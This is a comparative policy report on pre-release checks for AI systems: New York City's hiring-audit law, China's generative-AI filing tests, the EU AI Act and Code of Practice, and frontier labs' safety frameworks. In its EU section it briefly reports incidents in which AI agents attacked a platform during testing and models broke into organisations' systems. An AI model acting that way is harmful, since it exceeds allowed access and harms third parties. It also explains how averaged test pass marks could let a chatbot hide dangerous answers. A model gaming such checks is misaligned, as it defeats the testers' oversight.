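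The law also holds employers responsible for software that vendors usually make. Vendors have the training data and know how the model works, but employers and their auditors often can't see the data or inspect the model. The city put the duty on employers because it has power over companies that hire there but little over vendors based elsewhere. Employers are also only partly to blame for missing data, since the city forbids them to fill the gaps by inferring an applicant's race or sex. Vendors can fairly object that a low ratio may reflect the cut-off score a customer chose.

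Industry lobbying helped shape the definition of a covered tool, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite. This weakens employers' complaint that the definition is confusing.

The law also requires an audit of the software but not of the people who would replace it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That might count as a success, since the employer gave up a tool instead of using it unaudited, but applicants are worse off if the company's recruiters are more biased than the software was, and no audit will reveal it. Giving up the tool would then be a false block, as can happen in drug regulation, except that here it is not even known whether the change helped or harmed applicants.

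### Developments in 2026

The Comptroller's report has not yet led to a visible change in enforcement. In June, National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described tighter enforcement as a possibility if the department carried out the recommendations. There is no known amendment to the audit requirement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study and a report on how algorithmic tools affect employees.

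The legal risk of publishing a low ratio has fallen at the federal level and risen slightly under New York State law. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group unintentionally. The EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring the same year, according to The Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026). In December 2025 New York State wrote disparate impact into its human rights law, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains. State courts had already accepted such claims, so the amendment mostly confirms a risk that employers in the city already faced.

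Other states have been reluctant to adopt the audit requirement. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions and required employers to disclose when they use AI in those decisions. Connecticut's rules, which take effect in October 2027, draw on the New York City law and keep its notice requirements but not the bias audit.

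## China's filing requirement before public launch

In mainland China, the government examines many AI services before the public can use them. A company that wants to launch a chatbot sends documents and test accounts to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and receives a filing number if the service passes. Under New York City's hiring law, by contrast, no official has to approve a tool before it is used. According to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing by 31 October 2026.

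### Which services must file

The requirement grew out of rules for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed. Since 2022, providers have had to file any such algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that it could influence what people think or bring them together to act. Later rules extended the requirement to AI-generated images, video and voices, and then to large language models, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), a comparison of China and the UK.

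The rules for language models are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which most English sources call the Interim Measures. Seven national agencies issued them, and they took effect in August 2023. An earlier draft would have required every provider of a public generative AI service to apply for a security assessment. The final Article 17 limits the duty to services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, as the Library of Congress (2023) explains. In practice this still covers many services, including assistants built into Apple, Huawei and Samsung phones, which are among the filed services listed in 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*.

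Article 17 requires providers to conduct a security assessment under national rules and to file their algorithms, but it doesn't say that an official must approve a service before launch. The algorithm filing alone wouldn't keep a service from launching, because a provider can submit it up to ten working days after launch, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies. The deployment gate is a separate procedure called large-model filing, which regulators run on the basis of Article 17. The guide describes it as a filing for going online.

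### From application to filing number

The provider first gets a form from the CAC's provincial office, tests its own service and assembles the documents. According to the Guangzhou guide, these include a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules that data labellers followed, the keywords the service blocks and the test questions. The provider also supplies test accounts with and without its added moderation filters, so officials can tell whether a refusal comes from the model or a filter.

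The provincial office reads the documents and runs a technical test. If the service fails, the provider revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. If it passes, the province sends the application to the central CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical evaluation. A service that fails at this stage must repeat the filing. One that passes gets a number, which the CAC publishes and the provider must display in the product along with the model's name.

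The guide sets no deadline for either review and gives developers no right to launch if officials are slow. Developers must therefore wait for the reviews to finish, whereas Gottheimer's US bill would permit release after 60 days at most. The public also learns little from the process. The CAC's notices count completed filings but leave out rejected applications and test scores, so users can check that a chatbot has a filing number but not how well it did in testing.

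### The required tests

In February 2024 TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, published a detailed test for providers, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect in November 2025. The standard keeps the test's pass marks, and *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* describes it as the de facto benchmark for large-model filing.

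Both documents list 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. The others cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to people's rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

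The provider writes its own test questions and should update them at least once a month. It then tests the model on random samples from three question banks.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content the model generates | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
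| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

People mark one sample of answers to the content questions, and software such as a keyword filter or classification model marks another. At least 90 percent of the answers in each sample have to pass.

The limit on needless refusals stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses almost everything. The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health. A chatbot that refuses every question that mentions politics would therefore fail, although the provider decides how hard the questions are.

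People also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, and at least 96 percent of them must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" content. The developer may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its material is illegal or "unhealthy".

Under the 2024 document, an independent audit was optional, because a provider could do the safety assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it did its own, the report had to be signed by the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. In both cases, the state made the final decision. Much of the assessment protects the state's own political authority, so the state isn't a neutral examiner. Some companies that have to undergo the assessment, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud, also helped draft the national standard.

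### A service that passes and one that fails

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot on 1,000 content questions. The human markers find 940 clean answers, and the software finds 950 in a second sample of 1,000. The chatbot passes all three tests because it also refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse (about 97 percent) and only 9 of the 300 it should answer (3 percent).

A competitor's chatbot with a stricter filter gives 990 clean answers in each sample and refuses 299 of the 300 questions it should refuse. But it also refuses 45 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 15 percent, many of them about Chinese history. That is three times the limit, so the chatbot fails even though its answers were cleaner. The competitor has to loosen the filter and test again.

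These pass marks are averages, and neither document sets a separate one for each risk. The content bank needs only 50 questions about promoting terrorism among its 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A chatbot could answer all 25 badly, make no other mistakes and score 97.5 percent. It could also pass the refusal test, whose bank needs only 20 questions on terrorism among 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A chatbot that answered all 12 and refused the rest would still have a refusal rate of 96 percent. Officials may notice such a pattern in their own testing. Still, a test that allows one bad answer in ten is much better suited to insults and factual errors than to instructions for making a weapon, where one answer may be enough to cause serious harm.

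### The number of services filed

The CAC had registered only 64 services by December 2023 (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 new filings in 2025. Another 497 followed in the first ten months of 2026.

| End of month | Completed filings | Products registered by the lighter route |
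|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These are not counts of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

The lighter route, registration, is for products that directly use a model that has already been filed. A company that builds a homework helper on somebody else's filed model, for example, registers it with the local CAC office and doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report. Sabio (2026), in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, recommends that foreign companies consider this route. Registration has become more common than full filing, with 224 registrations and 133 full filings in September and October 2026. It saves officials from testing the same model hundreds of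 times, but they may miss problems the homework helper's developer introduced. A flaw they overlooked in the original model would also spread to every product built on it.

### Waiting times and removals

The CAC doesn't publish waiting times, so there is no reliable figure for a typical delay. Apple's AI features completed their filing in July 2026 after a long wait for Chinese users, according to 天极网. But Apple reportedly also needed a Chinese supplier for the part that runs on remote servers, so the review may explain only some of the wait. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a consultant's guide for foreign companies, warns that filing can affect the launch schedule, the design of the model and where a company hosts it.

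More is known about products that companies launched without permission. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that in July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the permits required under earlier rules. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI, and unfiled products were among its first targets. By June, platforms directed by Shanghai's regulator had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules, according to Mondaq's legal review of the year, *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The review doesn't specify how many of these lacked a filing. It adds that penalties across the country mostly concerned content or filing.

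### What the industry's growth shows

China's AI industry has grown quickly under this filing requirement. ABC Color reported that more than 700 million people used generative AI by the end of June 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026) counted 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months. So a mandatory check before launch doesn't by itself prevent rapid growth, which weakens the claim that a US gate would give China the lead.

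But the industry might have grown faster without the filing requirement. Nobody can observe that alternative, and the CAC doesn't report how many services it turned away or how many companies gave up. Peltzman's lost drugs were equally hard to count. The requirement may also have been a light burden because its test is fairly easy. A developer can prepare 3,000 questions and adjust its filters much faster than an outside auditor can examine training records and interview staff, so the Chinese case is weak evidence of how much a thorough audit would burden developers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the national standard, also doubted that regulators could enforce its stricter provisions in such a competitive and fast-moving industry.

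Frequent updates are another weak point. The national standard calls for providers to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but the CAC recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026. It seems unlikely that only one of more than a thousand services changed its model in those two months, so most updates probably reach users without a new government review.

### Internal use and published weights

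The filing requirement covers services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A Chinese developer can therefore use a new model to write code or improve its next model without filing, however capable the model is. It also doesn't need to file if it sells the model only to customers abroad.

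Publishing model weights alone also seems to fall outside the filing requirement, although the Measures don't expressly exempt it. The Measures regulate services that generate content for the public, whereas a developer that posts weights online is offering a file for download. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) similarly found that the rules do not seem to target open-source models specifically. If the developer also runs a chatbot on the model, the chatbot needs a filing, but by then the developer may already have published the weights, which it can't recall.

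### Moves towards testing for severe risks

The 2024 test document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these risks. The national standard that followed dropped the passage, so the filing test, as written, now addresses catastrophic risks less than it did in 2024.

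Other rules have tightened slightly. In October 2025 China revised its Cybersecurity Law to call for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Emergency guidance issued in September 2025 requires providers to report serious incidents, but the examples Mondaq describes are large data leaks and serious violations of socialist core values. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the existing assessments could be extended to more severe threats. This is plausible because the CAC can already hold back a service and has access to the unfiltered model behind it, but it would still need tests for those threats and staff to run them.

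China's new ethics rules may also cover some AI development that never leads to a public service, though institutions would do most of the checking themselves. According to Mondaq, a draft from August 2025 would require an institution working on highly autonomous decision-making systems to get a review by outside experts after its own initial review. China has since issued rules on AI ethics review. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes the approach as self-review, with expert review for high-risk cases.

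Sources disagree on whether China's rules cover AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as producing text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the Chinese regime reaches agents "not at all", while *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing agents, notes that agents overlap with the generative services that must undergo assessment. Both can be right, because an agent offered to the public may need a filing, but the filing test scores only what the agent writes, not what it does. Regulators are drafting a mandatory security standard for agent applications, which could begin to fill that gap.

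## Checks before market entry in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also requires checks before some AI systems reach the market, but officials seldom carry them out. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. Before selling a high-risk system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, a company must put it through a conformity assessment, which the company usually does itself. The most capable general-purpose models need no approval before release, but their developers must assess the risks, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can intervene afterwards. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them six days beforehand.

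### How a high-risk system gets to market

The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and policing, or if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment, such as a medical device or a lift. As in New York, the company first decides whether the rules cover its system, because it can conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk. Unlike a New York employer, it must then document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, so authorities can find the companies that claimed the exemption.

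The provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, has to ensure that the system meets requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that the system meets them, and Article 43 of the Act determines who carries it out.

Most providers of systems on the list use a procedure called internal control. The provider checks that its quality management complies with the Act, compares the system's technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it built the system as documented. It then declares "on its sole responsibility" that the system complies, according to the Act's Annex VI, as reproduced in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*.

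The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an organisation (often a private testing company) designated by a national authority. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and documentation, receives the training and test data, and can run its own tests. If these aren't enough to establish whether the system complies, it can ask for access to the trained model. This process is close to an audit. The provider can't sell the system if the notified body refuses a certificate, so a private company can block a sale. The provider generally chooses and pays the notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest that private auditors have elsewhere.

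Among the systems on the list, only biometric ones can need a notified body. These identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions from physical features. Their providers can still use internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If the standards don't exist, the provider must go to a notified body. For AI in medical devices, lifts and similar products, the assessment already required for the product must also cover the AI requirements.

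After either procedure the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the system. It may then sell the system in all 27 member states without asking each government for approval. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears next to the marking, so a marking without a number rests only on the provider's own assessment.

The provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes it planned and described in the original assessment don't count as substantial, so it can update its system regularly without starting again each time. This is more workable than a full review of every version, but it relies on the provider to predict how its system will change.

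### A CV-screening tool with no outside auditor

Suppose a company makes a program that ranks job applicants and wants to sell it across Europe after the high-risk rules begin. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the system isn't biometric, so the company uses internal control. Its engineers find in testing that the program advances women at 0.70 times the rate of men. The Act requires the company to look for bias and reduce it but sets no minimum ratio. The engineers adjust the program, record what they did, and decide that the remaining difference is acceptable. A manager signs the declaration, the company registers the program, and sales begin. The program has gone through the Act's pre-market procedure without anyone outside the company examining it.

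New York would require a published figure from an independent auditor, whereas the European company keeps its own figure in technical documentation that authorities can request but applicants can't. But the European rules cover much more than one statistic, and they put the duty on the vendor instead of the employer.

Self-assessment still gives providers some reason to comply. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and national authorities can order it to withdraw the system. Inspectors can also check the documentation. But this deters careless providers only if inspections happen, and New York's enforcement record isn't encouraging.

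### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer doesn't need permission to release such a model, but must tell the Commission about it, test it (including by simulating attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

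The details are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Working groups of independent experts drafted its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Signing doesn't prove that a developer complies with the Act, but developers that don't sign have to show compliance some other way.

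A signatory first writes a safety framework that states which levels of risk it will accept and what protections each level requires. It must confirm this framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then give an unredacted copy to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days. The AI Office may therefore have only about a week to read the framework before launch.

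The signatory must also complete a full risk assessment before launch, identifying the risks, analysing each one and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the signatory adds protections and assesses the model again. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the signatory records the results in a Model Report and submits it to the AI Office before placing the model on the market.

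The signatory itself decides whether to go ahead, based on whether it considers the risks acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) calls this the "go/no-go" decision. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, and the Code sets no waiting period in which the Office could object. A developer could therefore launch the model after submitting the report but before any official had read it.

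The Code covers earlier stages of a model's life than China's filing requirement. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. They must also state in their frameworks whether governments or other outsiders have any influence over the decision to continue, though a developer can satisfy this requirement by writing that they have none.

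### When the Code calls for outside evaluators

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are supposed to have their models tested by outsiders as well as internally. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security rules. In return, the developer gives them much deeper access than most outside testers get, including the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety restrictions.

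This is still an evaluation rather than an audit, and the evaluators can't block a release. Their findings inform the developer's decision, but it could still judge the risk acceptable after a worrying report and would then have to defend that judgment to the AI Office.

One of the Code's two exceptions lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the Code's process. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists comparable benchmark scores among the criteria. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging" and said it helps keep the Code focused on the frontier. That aim seems sensible when qualified evaluators are scarce, because testing a minor variant of a model they have already tested is a poor use of their time.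 The exception should also matter least for the most capable new models, which by definition have no equally capable predecessor. But small changes can add up, as with medical devices, and the tenth model may be very different from the one that outsiders tested.

A developer can also go without outside evaluation if it has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed, so a shortage of evaluators does not delay release. Much depends on what counts as a reasonable effort. If a developer offers evaluators only one week and only the ability to send the model questions, qualified evaluators may decline, and the developer will have found none. The exception is defensible only if the AI Office checks the terms the developer offered.

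If the EU AI Act's high-risk rules applied today, a face-recognition provider that needed a notified body and couldn't find one would have to keep its system off the market, while a frontier developer that couldn't find an evaluator could still launch its model.

### What the Commission can do after release

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order developers to reduce risks and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission can therefore block a model, but developers don't have to wait for an evaluation before releasing one.

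Developers that placed a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply, so a company can have a newer model already under the rules and an older one still in its grace period.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its new powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The requests followed incidents in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems.

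According to Mondaq, the Commission sent these requests in two sets. One, on copyright and training data, went to more than thirty companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The other covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients of the second set, so the number of companies that had to account for their safety testing is not public. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. Press reports such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) made the requests sound like a broad safety investigation by saying that the Commission had written to more than thirty companies about safety and copyright.

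In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It would then rely less on developers' reports and on outside evaluators, whom developers may fail to find.

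By 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) pointed out that a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law. As of early December the Commission is not known to have restricted a general-purpose model or fined its developer under the Act. Four months is too short to conclude that it won't, but it does show that a power to stop models can be slow to take effect compared with the industry, since a frontier developer may release a new model while officials are still examining the last one.

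The July incidents also happened during testing, before any sale, so a check at market entry would have come too late to prevent them. The Code's promises about development are more relevant, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a developer is keeping them.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

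| System | Who checks before sale | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | The provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and similar products | Whoever assesses the product, often a notified body | August 2027 | August 2028 |
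| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer, with outside evaluators under the Code | August 2025 | Unchanged |

The main reasons the Omnibus gives for the delay are that the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late. According to its preamble, applying the rules anyway would have risked a large increase in costs. The law firm Pinsent Masons similarly says the delay is meant to give policymakers more time to produce standards, tools and guidelines.

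This argument is strong for biometric systems and products, because the shortages of standards and notified bodies make each other worse. A biometric provider can assess itself only if it has standards to follow. Otherwise it needs a notified body, so delays in standards increase demand for notified bodies at a time when few may be ready. The same applies to manufacturers whose product law lets them avoid outside assessment by following standards. Under the Omnibus, they keep that option only if they also follow standards or official specifications for the AI requirements.

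The argument is weaker for the CV-screening company, which never needed a notified body and may legally comply without harmonised standards. Terms such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy are hard to apply without a standard, and a company that guessed in 2026 might have had to redo its work in 2027. That uncertainty made compliance harder, but not impossible. The EU could have postponed outside assessment alone and required the other providers to start testing and documenting their systems on the original date.

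Critics of postponement say it rewards delay. A company that prepared for August 2026 has spent money that its slower competitors saved. Governments that were late to set up their authorities got more time, and companies that help write the standards have less reason to hurry if the rules don't apply until the standards are finished. The next deadline also becomes less credible, so more companies may put off preparing in the hope of another extension.

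The treatment of existing systems adds to this objection, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then may keep selling the same model without certification. The CV-screening company therefore has 16 more months to launch a program that might never need a conformity assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The exemption also gives the company a reason not to improve the program. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless, but private employers' tools have no final deadline.

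The Commission originally proposed that the rules start six months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, or twelve months for products, and no later than the present dates. That would have allowed an earlier start if the standards arrived early. But companies wouldn't have known when to be ready, and the Commission could have delayed the start by withholding confirmation. Fixed dates remove that discretion, though the standards could still be late again.

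### The choice when checkers are missing

When too few people are available to do a required check, a legislator can block unchecked systems, waive the check or postpone the rule. The EU's rules include an example of each. Article 43 would block a biometric system that needed a notified body but couldn't find one, the Code waives outside evaluation when a developer can't find an evaluator, and the Omnibus postpones required checks.

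Blocking all unchecked systems keeps out safe systems as well as dangerous ones, and the companies can do little about it because they don't designate notified bodies. Blocking does pressure governments to supply the missing checkers, because every blocked company will complain. Waiving the check lets useful systems through but gives developers a reason to prefer a shortage of checkers. Postponing the check has the same effect as a waiver until the new date, and that effect can last much longer for systems that launch in the meantime. Postponement is at least public, whereas a waiver under the Code may be visible only to the developer and the AI Office.

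A legislator can also limit the waiver to urgent cases. The Act already allows national authorities to authorise particular high-risk systems before their assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life or public security. This suits a hospital that needs a diagnostic tool in an epidemic, but it wouldn't help an ordinary company waiting for an assessment.

A ban avoids the shortage of assessors because it doesn't require an assessment before launch. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that this ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, a year before the postponed hiring rules. Authorities can enforce it after a complaint, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. But a ban works best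 when people can recognise the forbidden output, and nobody can tell from one rejected application that a hiring program is biased.

The Omnibus is meant to increase the number of bodies that can assess AI systems. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them, if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for full designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for products begin. New applicants can use a single procedure to apply for both product and AI assessment. A body that has spent years testing lifts may know little about machine learning, so its assessments could miss more than a specialist's would. If the competence checks are lax, the EU will have enough certificates by August 2028, but the assessments behind them will not be thorough enough.

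## AI companies' own release rules under competition

The EU's Code of Practice and US federal law both leave the decision to release a model with its developer. The developer's own safety framework therefore largely determines whether a frontier model is held back until its safety tests are done. A framework can work as a deployment gate, but the company that wrote it can waive or rewrite it, and has a reason to when competitors may launch first. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, and dropped the promise in February 2026, partly because its competitors might not stop too.

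### How a company gates its own releases

A safety framework usually starts from capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". According to METR, a model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

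According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test a model and write a report on whether it has reached the High or Critical threshold. At High, the company needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and at Critical it needs them during development too. A second report describes the safeguards and how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reads both reports and recommends approval, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership then decides. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that the leaders can also decide without the group, although the board can reverse their decisions.

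Suppose a company that sets its own release rules finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Its engineers add a filter, its testers fail to get around it, its safety group recommends release, and its chief executive agrees. The company has followed its own rules, but nobody outside it has examined the model or decided whether the filter was good enough.

Anthropic's process involves outsiders a little more. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The policy requires an outside review if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from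 the board, can also request a review.

The reviewers see a nearly complete report and may publish their disagreements. But the chief executive has normally approved the report before the board gets it, and the reviewers receive it within a week of the board. They then have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic doesn't have to hold a model back in the meantime. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's procedures, but that review doesn't assess whether Anthropic's decisions were safe.

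### Four disputed releases

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that some safety staff had felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the paper that one week had been enough to complete them, but that the schedule had been tight. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It published the system card in August.

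Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. A Google product head told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the company had already tested the model for safety. The complaint was therefore about late publication, not missing tests. But the public was already using the model and could not check Google's assurance until the card appeared.

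OpenAI published no system card when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. That may have been fair, since OpenAI had more capable models. But OpenAI alone decided whether its usual practice applied, much as employers in New York decide whether the hiring law covers their software. The same month, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI gave a more favourable explanation for faster reviews in its framework update, saying that it was improving models more often and had built automated tests to keep up, alongside slower checks by experts.

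xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and a card followed in August. Stelling and colleagues add that an earlier draft of xAI's framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final version, which xAI also published in August, had no such thresholds.

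The four cases show that a company can launch a model before outsiders have any results to examine, and face no formal penalty. They do not show that any company released a model it knew to be dangerous. Only the GPT-4o case involved a direct claim that staff had rushed the tests, and that claim came from anonymous sources.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

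Scores for outside checks were mostly low:

| Commitment | Highest score | Who achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside verification that security against theft is sufficient | 25% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Outside verification that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | 25% | OpenAI, G42 |
| External audit of the framework | 90% | G42 |
| Letting outside evaluators report without interference | 0% | Nobody |

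G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, scored well on the external audit criterion because it promised a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic scored 75 percent and OpenAI 50 percent on the same criterion. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's high marks warrant some caution.

The scores measure written promises, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly, and one that makes detailed promises and breaks them will score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and say that outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent audits. They scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite.

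Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers companies' practices as well as their promises. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, with 2.66 out of 4, and OpenAI followed with 2.28, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, clear decision-makers and "genuinely independent audits".

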